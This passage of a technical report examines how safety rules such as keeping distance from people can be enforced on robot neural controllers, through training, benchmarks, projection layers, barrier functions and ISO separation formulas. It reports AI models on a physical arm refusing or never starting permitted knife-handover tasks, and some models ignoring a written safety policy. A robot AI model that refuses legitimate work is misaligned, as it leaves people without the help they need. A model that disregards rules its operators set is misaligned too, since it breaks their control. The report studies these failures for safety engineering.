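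Engineers can train the network further on examples that respect the rule. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this on a large scale for vision-language-action models. A motion planner, which calculates collision-free paths from the exact positions of objects, generated the demonstrations, and 19,664 remained after human screening. One test required a robot arm to reach past hands holding unfamiliar objects. With 50 demonstrations per task, 12.7 per cent of attempts by a strong model called π0.5 ended in a collision. With 500 per task, 10.0 per cent did, so ten times the data removed about a fifth of the collisions. The planner, which had the exact geometry, never collided.

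When Cui and colleagues took the obstacles off the table, the arm went straight to its target, so the network must have learned to detour around obstacles rather than simply memorised detours. This counts in favour of teaching by example. But nobody can find the learned margin in the weights, and changing it from five centimetres to ten means producing new demonstrations and training again, whereas in a written rule it means changing one number.

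Engineers can design some networks so that the output satisfies a constraint whatever the weights are. This works only if they can state the constraint in quantities that the network or its designer has access to, which they can't do for many rules.

### "Person" is not a variable

Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, point out that a vision-language-action model has no input that represents free space, let alone people or private rooms. To apply the half-metre rule, someone has to add a second model that turns the camera image into "person, 0.43 metres". The rule can then be no more reliable than that model. If the detector misses a person in one encounter out of 200, even a flawless distance check will fail in that encounter.

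These models find it harder to recognise danger in video than in text. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, built test scenarios from American hospital injury reports. Given a written description, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 chose the most likely injury from four options 92.3 per cent of the time on average. On videos, accuracy was 27 per cent lower for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 per cent lower for GPT-5. The smaller, faster versions that would fit on a robot generally did worse than the large ones.

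Those models are now more than a year old. In July 2026, Hansen and Xu reported in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that Google's newer robot-reasoning model halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. That is useful, but a safety engineer also needs to know how often it fails. Google DeepMind warns in *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* that an earlier version of this feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

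People are visible, but a private room may look like any other room, and whether a bedroom counts as private can depend on who sleeps there and what they have agreed to. Whether data is "necessary", as in "only the personal data that is necessary", can't be seen at all. A developer could pay people to label thousands of images as necessary or unnecessary and train a classifier on the labels. But the labellers would then be making the legal judgement, probably without knowing what the data was for, and the classifier would reproduce their guesses.

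### Training buys compliance on average

Suppose the detector is perfect and the rule is exact. The training method best suited to such a rule is constrained reinforcement learning, in which the robot receives a reward r for progress and a separate cost c for breaking the rule. The algorithm looks for the policy that solves

maximise E[Σ rₜ] subject to E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d

Here t counts the time steps in an episode (one attempt at the task), E means the average over many episodes, and d is the budget. Let c be 1 each time the robot breaks the half-metre rule and 0 otherwise, and set d to 0.01. A policy that breaks the rule once in every hundred episodes averages 0.01 violations per episode, which exactly meets the budget. A policy that follows the rule in 999 episodes and breaks it ten times in the thousandth has the same average, so it also satisfies the constraint. If each delivery is an episode,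 a robot that makes 200 deliveries a day could break the rule twice a day and still satisfy the constraint. If each delivery independently carries a 1 per cent risk of a violation, the chance of completing a hundred without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

A common way of solving the problem also tends to use up the budget. It maximises reward minus a penalty λ for each violation, raising λ while violations exceed d and lowering it when they fall below. If cutting past a nurse saves time worth 5 points of reward, the shortcut is worth taking when λ is 3 but not when it is 6. Once violations drop below the budget, though, λ falls until some shortcuts are worth taking again.

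Setting d to zero rules out all violations in principle, because costs are never negative and can average zero only if every cost is zero. However, a robot can easily satisfy this constraint by never moving. The algorithm also has to estimate the average from a limited number of episodes, usually simulated. After 3,000 episodes without a violation, the true rate could still be about one in a thousand (the 95 per cent upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of episodes). Even that estimate holds only for situations like those in the simulator.

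Counting violations also ignores how bad they are. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) observe in *SafeVLA-Bench* that, with a 200-newton limit on contact force, a simple count treats a 201-newton contact the same as a 500-newton impact. They instead score how far the worst violation exceeds the limit. An engineer could limit the average of such a score, but the robot could then offset an occasional heavy blow by making fewer light contacts.

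Safety training still helps. Fan and colleagues recorded 1,600 runs of π0.5 and picked out 607 pairs in which both runs completed the task but only one stayed within the safety limits. Training the model to favour the safe run raised the share of safe episodes from 85.0 to 90.8 per cent, averaged over three repetitions, and lowered task success by less than one percentage point. This cut unsafe episodes by more than a third with little effort. The robot still broke a limit in about one episode in eleven, which would be hard to defend if the limit were a legal requirement.

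### Exceptions and conflicts

"Keep the bottle upright" is usually a sensible rule, but a robot has to break it to put the bottle in a wine rack. Fan and colleagues limit the tilt of a carried object to 15 degrees and had to suspend the limit for this task. They wrote the exception outside the network by tagging each task and using a shared set of rules to determine which limits apply. The policies never receive the tags as input. Even this explicit exception is crude because it lasts for the whole episode, so the benchmark won't record a violation if the robot tips the bottle over on the way to the rack.

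In one of Fan and colleagues' simulated kitchen tasks, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run of every policy broke at least one limit. The policies may all be bad at staying within the limits, or the task may be impossible within them. The researchers acknowledge that their data can't show which. More training can't settle whether the limits or the task should take priority, so someone has to decide.

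Legal duties can conflict too. For example, the Machinery Regulation's recording duty may conflict with privacy law when the recordings show people. Asimov's fictional laws ranked avoiding harm to people above obeying orders, and obeying orders above the robot's own survival. A network trained on a single reward learns to trade one harm against another. If the reward deducts 10 points for coming too close to a person and 4 for dropping a tray, three dropped trays lose 12 points, so training will favour crowding the person to save the trays. Under a strict ranking, no number of trays would justify that. Raising the penalty for crowding to 1,000 makes such trades rarer, but may also produce a robot that won't enter a busy ward.

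A similar excess of caution has appeared on real robots. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had general-purpose AI models control a robot arm. The tasks included moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing someone a small knife. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon never completed either task safely. In some trials the arm carried the knife far away from the waiting hand, and in many it never began the required movement. The two GPT-6 models had rarely declined such tasks in simulation. There were only a few physical trials, but they show why the rule "keep blades away from people" isn't enough for a robot that also has to hand people knives.

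### How often do robot models break the rules?

Published figures range from under 3 per cent of attempts to more than 75 per cent. Much of the variation comes from differences in what the researchers counted and what the model had already learned.

LIBERO-Safety has 75 simulated tasks. In the physical ones, any violation ends the attempt and counts as a failure, but an attempt can also fail without one. π0.5 did best of the eight vision-language-action models tested, with success rates between 35.3 per cent (grasping objects in unfamiliar orientations) and 88.7 per cent (working with a simulated person). On the basic table-top tasks, it succeeded in 58.0 per cent of attempts and collided in only 2.7 per cent. Cui and colleagues attribute failures without a collision mainly to clumsy paths, which jam the arm or use up the time, and to reaching for the wrong object. Rearranging the objects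 on the table raised the collision rate to 6.3 per cent.

Without this kind of training, the same model does far worse. Wilkinson and colleagues tested π0.5 on SafeLIBERO, a benchmark that adds obstacles to older tasks, and it avoided collisions in only 23.1 per cent of cases. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, tested it mostly with moving obstacles. It completed 62.93 per cent of the tasks but disturbed the obstacle in 65.62 per cent of them, and a physical arm touched the obstacle in 11 of 16 attempts. The scenes and the definitions of a collision differ between these studies, so training doesn't account for the whole gap. Nobody had given π0.5 a rule about the added obstacles, so these figures are better read as its default behaviour than as a failure to follow a rule.

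SafeVLA-Bench also applies safety limits afterwards to policies trained only to finish tasks. Fifteen policies completed more than 90 per cent of the table-top tasks but broke a limit in 18 to 28 per cent of attempts. In the harder kitchen tasks, policies broke a limit in 38 to 56 per cent of their successful attempts. Policies that succeeded more often were not much safer. Among five kitchen policies tested under the same conditions, success ranged from 43.1 to 81.9 per cent, while the share of safe episodes stayed between 48.9 and 52.0 per cent.

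Some of these limits are strict, such as counting it as a violation to nudge a nearby object by more than five millimetres, and the simulator only approximates contact forces. Different thresholds would change the percentages, though Fan and colleagues found that moderate changes left the ranking of the policies largely intact. Under any reasonable threshold, a buyer still can't infer compliance from a high success rate.

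### Rules written as text

The easiest way to give a model a rule is to write it in the prompt. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, call a set of such rules a robot constitution. They generated constitutions automatically from real-world data, added a process that amends the rules to make them more nuanced, and tested the results on ASIMOV, a Google DeepMind benchmark with 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions. The best result beat both human-written constitutions and no constitution, but it agreed with people's judgements only 84.3 per cent of the time.

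The next version, ASIMOV-2.0, includes narrower rules about the robot's own body. A model receives an image and a limit such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg", and must point to the objects that it may handle. In 164 such tests, Jindal and colleagues found that the models of September 2025 broke the stated limit between 38.6 and 75 per cent of the time. For the best models, limits on what the gripper could hold were among the most common sources of error. The prompt stated the rule clearly, so the difficulty was in working out which objects in the image it covered. More computation before answering generally helped, and so did further training. After training on only 200 examples that spelled out the reasoning object by object, a Gemini robotics model had a lower violation rate than any of the major models.

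The latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic (July 2026), tests a reasoning model that directs a separate vision-language-action model. It measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 beats its predecessor and other leading models on related tests of following safety instructions and noticing people.

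*ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying autonomous robots, calls ASIMOV-Agentic necessary but insufficient, because it tests a model and doesn't establish what a particular robot may do at a particular site. That seems right, since the hospital needs to know about this robot, with this gripper, in its own corridors. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *EmbodiSafety* that tests centred on rule-following don't show whether a model understands hazards. An inspector may only need to check the rule, but understanding matters wherever the rule is incomplete, as when a half-metre limit doesn't cover the danger of a pot of boiling soup.

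The most recent evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues, who tested six leading models in November 2026 on up to 92 simulated tasks and 13 physical ones. Without a written safety policy, the share of harmful runs ranged from 9.06 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon in simulation to 76.92 per cent (10 of 13 runs) for Grok 4.7 on the physical arm. "Harmful" includes near misses, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand.

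Zhu and colleagues then gave the models a written policy and added separate checks on their actions. Harm fell for every model, and for GPT-6 Astra it fell from 11.23 per cent to zero in 276 simulated runs. Because the policy and the checks were introduced together, the results don't show how much the policy achieved alone. The logs suggest that it helped, since the first check stopped only about half of the unsafe requests, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, with the policy in their prompts, refused the rest. However, they might have refused some of these anyway. Gemini 4 Argon appeared to ignore the policy in some runs, and 5.80 per cent of its simulated runs remained harmful. A written rule probably makes a capable model safer, but a manufacturer can't certify that the model will follow it.

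### Do spiking networks defeat an audit?

The problems described so far apply to both spiking and non-spiking networks. Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026), in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, argue that brain-inspired systems raise further problems because they break three assumptions behind current AI audits. Auditors treat the amount of computation as a sign of capability and risk, expect fixed weights that they can inspect and copy, and expect the developer to declare the training data. A neuromorphic chip computes with sparse spikes, may change its own weights during use, and may learn from whatever its sensors pick up.

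The argument runs together two properties, spiking and plasticity, that a designer can choose separately. Separating them gives a different picture:

| Audit assumption | Frozen conventional network | Frozen spiking network | Network that learns in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation indicates risk | Fails for small controllers | Fails for small controllers | Fails for small controllers |
| Weights are fixed and open to inspection | Holds, but the weights explain little | Holds, but the weights explain little | Fails |
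| The developer can declare the training data | Holds for small networks, strained for large ones | Holds for the flight controllers described earlier | Fails |

The point about computation also applies to networks without plasticity, and almost as well to networks without spikes. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk in general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A billion training passes through the conventional Astrobee network, at about 30,000 operations each, come to 3 × 10¹³, a few trillionths of that threshold. Such a network could still drive a heavy machine into somebody. The threshold was never meant to cover robot controllers, and the Machinery Regulation bases its requirements on what a machine does rather than on a computation threshold.

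The main evidence Kashif and colleagues offer here is also irrelevant. They cite IBM's NorthPole chip, which ran a language model with about 73 times the energy efficiency of an Nvidia H100 graphics processor. The model was a conventional transformer with 3 billion frozen weights, so the chip did no learning during the test. The test measured the energy needed to run a model, whereas the legal threshold is based on the number of operations used to train one. The comparison also favored NorthPole, which handled 28 requests at a time while the H100 handled one.

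Plasticity makes a network's weights harder to audit. An auditor can copy the weights of a frozen spiking network and check later that the robot still has the same ones, so the flapping-wing robot and the small quadrotor described earlier would pose no special problem. If the chip changes its own weights, the copy no longer matches the controller. Kashif and colleagues add that these changes may happen in analogue circuits that are hard to record or reproduce, and that microscopic differences in weights can alter the behaviour of the whole network. The basic problem comes from learning during use, so a conventional network that kept training on the job would have it too.

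Inspecting weights is also less useful than the argument assumes. An auditor with all 5,248 weights of the Astrobee network can confirm which network it is and run tests on it, but can't tell from reading them whether it keeps half a metre from people. Spikes make one kind of explanation harder even when the weights are frozen. Methods that highlight the parts of an image behind a decision rely on a smooth response at one moment, but a spiking network's output depends on the timing of earlier pulses. Conventional networks with an internal memory have a milder form of the same problem.

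The argument is strongest on data. El Filali and colleagues could account for all the flight data, real and synthetic, that their spiking networks learned from. But a plastic controller in a hospital would learn from patients and visitors whom nobody listed in advance and who may not have consented. Training data is also hard to account for in large conventional models, since few developers could itemise the internet-scale collections of pictures and text on which they first trained their vision-language-action models.

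Kashif and colleagues propose two replacement measures. One is the energy used per output, which would show how efficient a chip is but not whether the robot is safe. The other is more promising. Many neuromorphic chips can raise a flag whenever a learning rule changes a connection, so a monitor could log the ratio

WTR = (weights changed in a time window) / (all weights)

If 200 of 100,000 connections change in a window, the ratio is 0.002. The chip could report this ratio without revealing the weights, and an operator could restrict any robot whose ratio passed a set limit. The ratio counts changes without measuring their size or effect. Two hundred changes might do nothing or might remove the robot's tendency to slow down near people. If microscopic differences matter as much as Kashif and colleagues say, a low ratio gives little assurance that the robot still behaves safely. A ratio of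 exactly zero is much more informative because it would support a manufacturer's claim that the network is frozen. On the narrower reading of "self-evolving", how the Machinery Regulation applies depends largely on whether that claim is true.

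## Can a rule be built into the network itself?

An engineer can build a simple limit on the output into the network, as Huebotter and colleagues did with the robot arm whose commands always lie between −1 and 1. Other researchers have extended this to limits that change with the robot's surroundings. Others have written if-then rules directly into the connections between spiking neurons, or made a network so small that people might be able to read it.

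### Correcting the output

Suppose a wheeled robot is driving with a wall on its right, and its network outputs two speeds, first for the right wheel and then for the left. The robot turns right when the left wheel is faster, so the rule requires the right wheel to turn at least as fast as the left. The network outputs (3, 5), which would steer the robot into the wall.

A projection layer is a final step that replaces a forbidden output with an allowed one, usually the nearest. For a single rule of the form a·y ≤ b, where y is the proposed output, the formula is

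P(y) = y − a · max(0, a·y − b) / ‖a‖²

In this case a is (−1, 1) and b is 0. The product a·y is −3 + 5 = 2, so the proposal breaks the rule by 2. Since ‖a‖² is also 2, the layer subtracts (−1, 1) and outputs (4, 4). The robot then drives straight ahead. If the network had proposed (5, 3), the maximum would have been 0 and the layer would have changed nothing.

The numbers in this example come from *HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024), but the wheels are this report's addition. In the paper, the first output must be at least x times the second, where x is an input. The result above is for x = 1. At x = 2, the same proposal becomes (4.4, 2.2). The limit can therefore change with the sensor readings while the weights stay the same.

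HardNet includes this layer during training, although an engineer could also add one to a finished network. The formula has a usable slope almost everywhere, so the training algorithm can adjust the weights to make the network perform the task well with the correction applied. Unlike the penalties described earlier, which lower the number of violations on average, the layer prevents any forbidden output, starting with the first training step.

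With several rules at once, finding the nearest allowed output usually requires an iterative solver. HardNet instead uses a single formula that always gives an allowed output, though not necessarily the nearest one. The formula works only if some output satisfies all the rules together and the rules are linearly independent, so there can't be more rules than outputs. (An upper and a lower limit on the same quantity count as one rule.) A robot with two motor commands can have at most two such rules, and adding a third, such as one for another obstacle, would require the slower solver.

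Min and Azizan also prove that if a large enough plain network can approximate a rule-abiding function as closely as desired, so can a network with the layer. Training may still fail to find such a network.

HardNet was tested on a simulated vehicle that had to get past two elliptical obstacles to reach its goal. In the table, cost combines distance from the goal and control effort, violations are totaled along the route, and time is the computation time for the whole test set.

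| Controller | Cost | Largest violation | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 422 | 157.6 | 0.23 |
| Network trained with a penalty | 480 | 6.9 | 0.22 |
| HardNet | 519 | 0 | 2.71 |
| Ordinary controller with a safety filter | 948 | 0 | 579 |

In a sample run, the penalised network appeared to clear the obstacles, but it cut into the safety margin around them. Removing the remaining violations raised the cost by 8 per cent, which seems modest. The comparison with the safety filter is less informative, because the filter only stays close to a controller designed without regard to obstacles and is not designed to reduce the cost.

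HardNet broke some constraints in a later simulation by Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*. They note that its formula can't handle too many constraints or linearly dependent ones, so the test probably fell outside the conditions of the proof. Their own layer projects the output onto various combinations of the constraints, discards any result that still breaks one, and keeps the remaining result nearest to the original output. It doesn't need the constraints to be independent, and it satisfied all of them in the same test.

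### From commands to distances

A distance rule limits where the robot will be, but the network may output only an acceleration. HardNet's driving test and BarrierNet, an earlier design, both use a control barrier function to convert a limit on the robot's state into a limit on its current command.

Xiao, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *BarrierNet*, simulated cars merging from two roads. Each car had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the one in front. With u as the car's acceleration, the rule becomes

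1.8 · u ≤ (speed of car ahead − own speed) + p · (gap − 1.8 · own speed)

A car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 40 metres behind one travelling at 18. The required gap is 36 metres, so the car has 4 metres to spare. If p is 1, the right-hand side is −2 + 4 = 2, and the car may accelerate at up to 1.1 metres per second squared. If p is 0.25, the right-hand side is −2 + 1 = −1, and the car must brake at 0.56 metres per second squared at least. Both values maintain the required gap, but the smaller one makes the car brake earlier.

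Engineers usually choose p by hand, which often makes the robot overcautious. In BarrierNet, the earlier layers of the network learn to set p for each situation by imitating a good controller. As long as p stays positive and doesn't change abruptly, a poor choice can make the car drive badly without making it break the rule.

That guarantee assumes exact equations for the car's motion and a command that updates continuously. A real controller updates in steps, and the car keeps moving between them. When Xiao and colleagues trained ten models to imitate a controller that drove right at the limit, the gap sometimes fell slightly below 1.8 seconds, but it never did when models imitated a more cautious controller. The number of rules must also be fixed before training, which is awkward for a robot in a corridor where people come and go.

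Their navigation test is more encouraging. They trained a simulated robot to drive around an obstacle with a radius of 6 metres, then enlarged the obstacle without retraining. A plain network followed its old path and hit the obstacle, while BarrierNet steered wider. The radius is an ordinary number in BarrierNet's final layer, which an inspector can read and an engineer can change.

### When the allowed commands come in separate pieces

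The layers described so far require the set of allowed outputs to be convex, meaning that any mixture of two allowed outputs must also be allowed. A robot heading for a pillar can safely steer 30 degrees to the left or right, but the average of the two is straight into the pillar. To apply one of these layers here, an engineer would have to choose a side in advance.

*ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) removes that restriction for sets made of several convex pieces with flat sides. An additional network estimates how far the proposed command is from each piece. The layer ignores any piece that is empty in the current situation, picks the remaining piece with the smallest estimated distance, and projects the command onto it. If the estimate is poor, the robot may go left when going right would have been shorter, but the command is still in an allowed piece, so the proof holds however badly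 the additional network is trained.

The tests used only a double integrator, which is a point moving along a line under a commanded acceleration. In one test, the controller had to imitate a simple formula while keeping the point's position and speed within a region made of two polygons. A network trained without the rule copied the formula with an error of only 0.000008 but often left the region. Repairing that network afterwards stopped the violations but raised the error to 0.8. ShardNet also had no violations, and its error was 0.3.

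In a harder test, Chung and Kousik defined the safe region with a second learned network, which split it into thousands of pieces. They started 3,000 runs inside the region and followed each for ten steps. In a region they had first verified mathematically, no run broke a rule. In an unverified region, 0.667 per cent of runs broke the safety constraint, and 0.167 per cent reached a point from which no command could keep them inside.

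Those failures occurred because the region included states that weren't safe. A car that is already too close and too fast is also in an unsafe state, because no available braking force will restore the gap in time. In such states, ShardNet has nothing to project onto and returns no command, so Chung and Kousik say it needs a backup controller. They also say that their verification method scales poorly. An arm with seven joints has at least fourteen state variables, compared with two for a point on a line.

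Projection also tends to put a corrected command exactly on the boundary of the allowed set, as with (4, 4) above, so even a small error afterward can push it over the limit. Moving the Astrobee controller to a neuromorphic chip introduced rounding errors, and similar rounding after a projection could have this effect. Chung and Kousik suggest aiming slightly inside the boundary when the region is unverified, and the same precaution would make sense here.

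### Adjusting the weights of continuous-time networks

Some brain-inspired controllers, including liquid networks, are neural ordinary differential equations (neural ODEs), which compute a rate of change and add it up over time. *On the Forward Invariance of Neural ODEs* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that can enforce a rule on such networks by changing their weights as they run. "Forward invariance" means that a system that starts out obeying the rule will keep obeying it.

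Suppose the output x must not exceed 10, and the network computes the rate of change of x as w·z. If the weight w is 2 and the signal z from the previous layer is 3, the rate is 6. One version of the method requires that the rate never exceed the remaining distance, 10 − x. At x = 3 the distance is 7, so the weight can stay at 2. At x = 8 the distance is 2, so the weight must drop to 2/3 for that step. With many weights and rules, a solver finds the smallest overall change to the weights that satisfies all the conditions. The method can also adjust weights in deeper layers, or the network's inputs.

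Xiao and colleagues tested the method on driving with noisy lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Across 100 cases, the plain neural ODE broke the safety limit, while the adjusted one stayed within it. BarrierNet and a fixed safety filter also stayed within the limit, but kept the car further from the other vehicle than necessary. In another test, the method kept a network's predictions of a simulated walking robot within 34 limits without losing accuracy.

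This approach makes a controller harder to audit. An inspector who copies its weights may find different ones a moment later, even though the network has learned nothing. A monitor that counts weight changes, as Kashif and colleagues propose, would also raise an alarm whenever the safety mechanism adjusted the weights. The inspector would need both the trained weights and the procedure that adjusts them.

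The method requires neurons with smooth response curves, so it suits liquid networks but not spiking ones, whose output jumps at the threshold. When the network steers a vehicle, enforcing a rule about the vehicle's position still needs equations for the vehicle's motion.

### Writing if-then rules into spiking neurons

Engineers can also calculate a spiking network's connections from written rules, without training it. *Symbolic Reasoning in Spiking Neurons* (Stewart, Choo and Eliasmith, 2010) uses this method to model three parts of the brain: the cortex, which holds information; the basal ganglia, which select actions; and the thalamus, which routes information between areas of the cortex.

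Their method, the Neural Engineering Framework, uses a group of neurons to represent a vector, or list of numbers. Each neuron has a preferred vector e and receives more current the better the represented vector x matches it:

J = α(e · x) + J_bias

Here α is the neuron's sensitivity and J_bias is a constant background current. The current makes the neuron spike in the usual way. A weighted sum of the group's spikes then gives an estimate of x, using a precomputed decoding vector d for each neuron. If a second group is to represent Mx, where M is any matrix the engineer chooses, the connection from neuron i in the first group to neuron j in the second is

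w_ij = α_j e_j · M d_i

The model gives each symbol, such as a letter of the alphabet, its own random vector of 250 numbers. One of its rules is "IF working memory contains A, THEN set working memory to B". For the IF part, the engineer sets M to the vector for A in the connections from working memory to the basal ganglia. The rule's neurons then receive a score for how closely the memory matches A. For example, with two-number vectors, if A is (1, 0), B is (0, 1) and working memory holds (0.9, 0.2), a slightly noisy version of A, then the rule that checks for A scores 0.9 and the rule that checks for B scores 0.2.

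The basal ganglia suppress every action except the one with the highest score. The THEN part of the rule is a group of neurons wired to send the vector for B through the thalamus to working memory. These neurons stay silent until the suppression lifts. Working memory then contains B, which triggers the next rule.

The complete model had 373,000 simulated neurons and, with 25 such rules, recited the alphabet in order. It could also follow a general rule to copy whatever letter it saw into working memory and continue from there. Its successor, described in *Spaun* (Stewart, Choo and Eliasmith, 2012), had 2.3 million neurons. It read images of digits and symbols and wrote its answers with a two-jointed arm. It switched between six tasks, including answering questions and completing patterns, without rewiring.

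The rules are approximate because the vectors are approximate. The error is inversely proportional to the number of neurons per dimension. Working memory used 10,000 neurons for 250 dimensions, or 40 per dimension, so using 80 per dimension would halve the error. An engineer can therefore improve accuracy by adding neurons but cannot make the rules exact, whereas a projection layer enforces a limit exactly.

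A more serious problem for safety is that the rules compete. Suppose "IF a person is near, THEN stop" scores 0.7 because the robot is unsure what it has detected, while "IF the path leads to the ward, THEN advance" scores 0.8, so the robot advances. An engineer could boost the stopping rule, but would then have to show that it outscores all the others in every situation where it should apply. None of the tasks in either paper tested a prohibition.

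The model is also slow. It takes around 50 milliseconds to choose an action, mainly because inhibitory signals in the basal ganglia last so long, whereas the small quadrotor described earlier needs a command every 2 milliseconds. Stewart, Choo and Eliasmith set the timing to match real brains, and a robot builder could choose faster settings. Nengo's *basal-ganglia* offers the selection circuit as a ready-made component. For now, the circuit looks better suited to choosing between tasks than to keeping a moving arm away from someone's face.

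### Nineteen neurons that people can read

Lechner, Hasani and colleagues proposed making the controller small enough to understand. In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (2020), they steered a car with a network of 19 control neurons and 253 connections. Hasani claimed in AIhub's *new sparse rnn architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020) that they could identify the role of every cell in any driving decision, which he said was impossible for larger models.

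The researchers plotted the activity of each control neuron as the car turned, which is practical with only 19 of them. But those neurons receive 32 features from a separate perception network instead of the camera image. MIT CSAIL's *New deep learning models require fewer neurons* explains that the two parts were trained together. If the perception network fails to pick out a pedestrian, an auditor could understand all 19 control neurons perfectly and find nothing wrong with them.

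A 2023 paper co-written by Lechner, Hasani and Daniela Rus gives a reason to doubt that such a network will follow rules. It concerns neural ODEs, the broader family to which their 19-neuron controller belongs. According to the paper, a neural ODE that has learned to follow a spiral will not avoid an object in its path, even if it was trained with a constraint to do so. The paper calls for a "fundamental fix" for safety-critical uses and cites the 2020 driving work among its examples. It proposes a mathematical constraint that does not involve reading the cells.

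This shows that a readable network can still break a rule, though it doesn't refute Hasani's claim about identifying what each cell does. The hand-written PID law described at the start has just three gains per axis, which any engineer can read, but it will still fly a robot into a wall if nobody has added a rule about walls.

### Where the facts come from

A projection layer can enforce "do not exceed this torque" with very little help, because torque is one of the network's outputs. "Stay half a metre from people" also requires a measurement of where the people are and a model of how the robot moves. The rule "do not film in the bathroom" is even simpler to write as a constraint:

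c ≤ 1 − r

Here c is 1 when the camera records and 0 when it doesn't, and r is 1 in a bathroom and 0 elsewhere. If the network proposes recording in a bathroom, the layer changes c from 1 to 0. But if r is wrongly 0, the layer allows the recording, because the values satisfy the constraint even though the robot is filming in a bathroom. Compiling the rule into spiking neurons doesn't solve this problem, because the IF part still needs something to put "bathroom" into working memory.

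The value of r could come from a map on which someone has marked the bathrooms. That would work well in a hospital with a fixed layout, provided the robot knows its position, but less well in a private home it has never visited. It could also come from a classifier that recognises bathrooms in camera images, but then the robot has to look into a bathroom, which it shouldn't do, in order to recognise it.

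## How does a separate safety layer stop a forbidden action?

A safety layer is a separate component that checks each proposed action before it reaches the motors. It needs the same information as a rule built into the network, but it doesn't change the network's weights or training. The rule about keeping away from people shows how an engineer turns a written requirement into a motor command.

### Turning "keep away from people" into a number

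A fixed limit of half a metre ignores speed. An arm that moves at a crawl can safely work closer to someone than an arm that needs half a metre just to brake. ISO's method, called speed and separation monitoring, therefore calculates how large the gap must be for the robot to stop before a person can reach it. The formula first appeared in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 in 2016. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, trace how it moved into the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, and ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) lists it as a normative annex, which means that anyone claiming to follow the standard has to apply it. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, write out the original version as

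S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_p is the protective separation distance. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) use a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, a reaction time of 0.15 seconds and braking at 2.5 metres per second squared. With that braking, an arm moving towards a person at 1 metre per second takes 0.4 seconds to stop. Their formula replaces the last three terms with a single margin of 0.25 metres.

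| Term | What it covers | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | The person's travel while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 × (0.15 + 0.4) | 0.88 |
| S_r | The robot's travel before the brakes act | 1.0 × 0.15 | 0.15 |
| S_s | The robot's travel while braking | 1.0² / (2 × 2.5) | 0.20 |
| C, Z_d, Z_r | How far a hand can reach into the sensor's field before detection, plus errors in the measured positions of person and robot | single margin | 0.25 |
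| S_p | Required gap | sum | 1.48 |

The person's walking accounts for more than half of the total distance, so the assumed walking speed matters more than the quality of the brakes. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes only 0.8 metres per second because its workspace is small. With that speed and the paper's other values (an arm moving at 0.3 metres per second and steady braking), the formula gives about 0.35 metres. At the usual walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, it gives 0.53 metres. An engineer who assumes the lower speed has to be sure that nobody will walk faster than that.

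The formula can also be solved for the robot's speed. With v_h for the walking speed, a for the braking rate, T for the reaction time and d for the present gap, the highest permitted speed is

v_max = √(v_h² + (aT)² + 2a(d − C)) − aT − v_h

With the values in the table, the arm may approach at 1 metre per second when the gap is 1.48 metres and at 0.56 metres per second when the gap is 1 metre. It must be standing still at 0.49 metres, so a half-metre rule is roughly what the ISO formula gives for a stationary robot.

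Marvel and Norcross (2016), in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, describe using observer systems outside the robot to stop forbidden actions. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), the observer is a laser scanner that monitors a protective field and a wider warning field around it. The arm runs at full speed while both fields are clear, slows in proportion to how far someone has crossed the warning field, and stops when they enter the protective field. If the protective field ends at 1.5 metres and the warning field at 3 metres, the arm runs at half speed when a person is at 2.25 metres.

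Fixed fields must always be large enough for the arm's highest speed. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a system that resizes a protective sphere around each link of the arm ten times a second, so the spheres shrink as the arm slows. Safety stops and slowdowns still added 11 per cent to production time.

A scanner also treats every obstacle as a person. Himmelsbach and colleagues consider this inefficient, since a passing delivery cart slows the arm as much as a worker would, and they propose thermal cameras to tell people from carts. However, a system that responds to every obstacle in the same way can't mistake a worker for a cart, so it doesn't need to recognise people in images, which the classifiers described earlier do only some of the time. A thermal camera would bring that problem back, particularly as clothing hides much of a person's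 heat.

### The control barrier function filter

Scanner fields can only slow or stop the robot on its existing path. A filter based on a control barrier function can also steer it. The engineer starts with a function h of the robot's state x, chosen so that

h(x) ≥ 0

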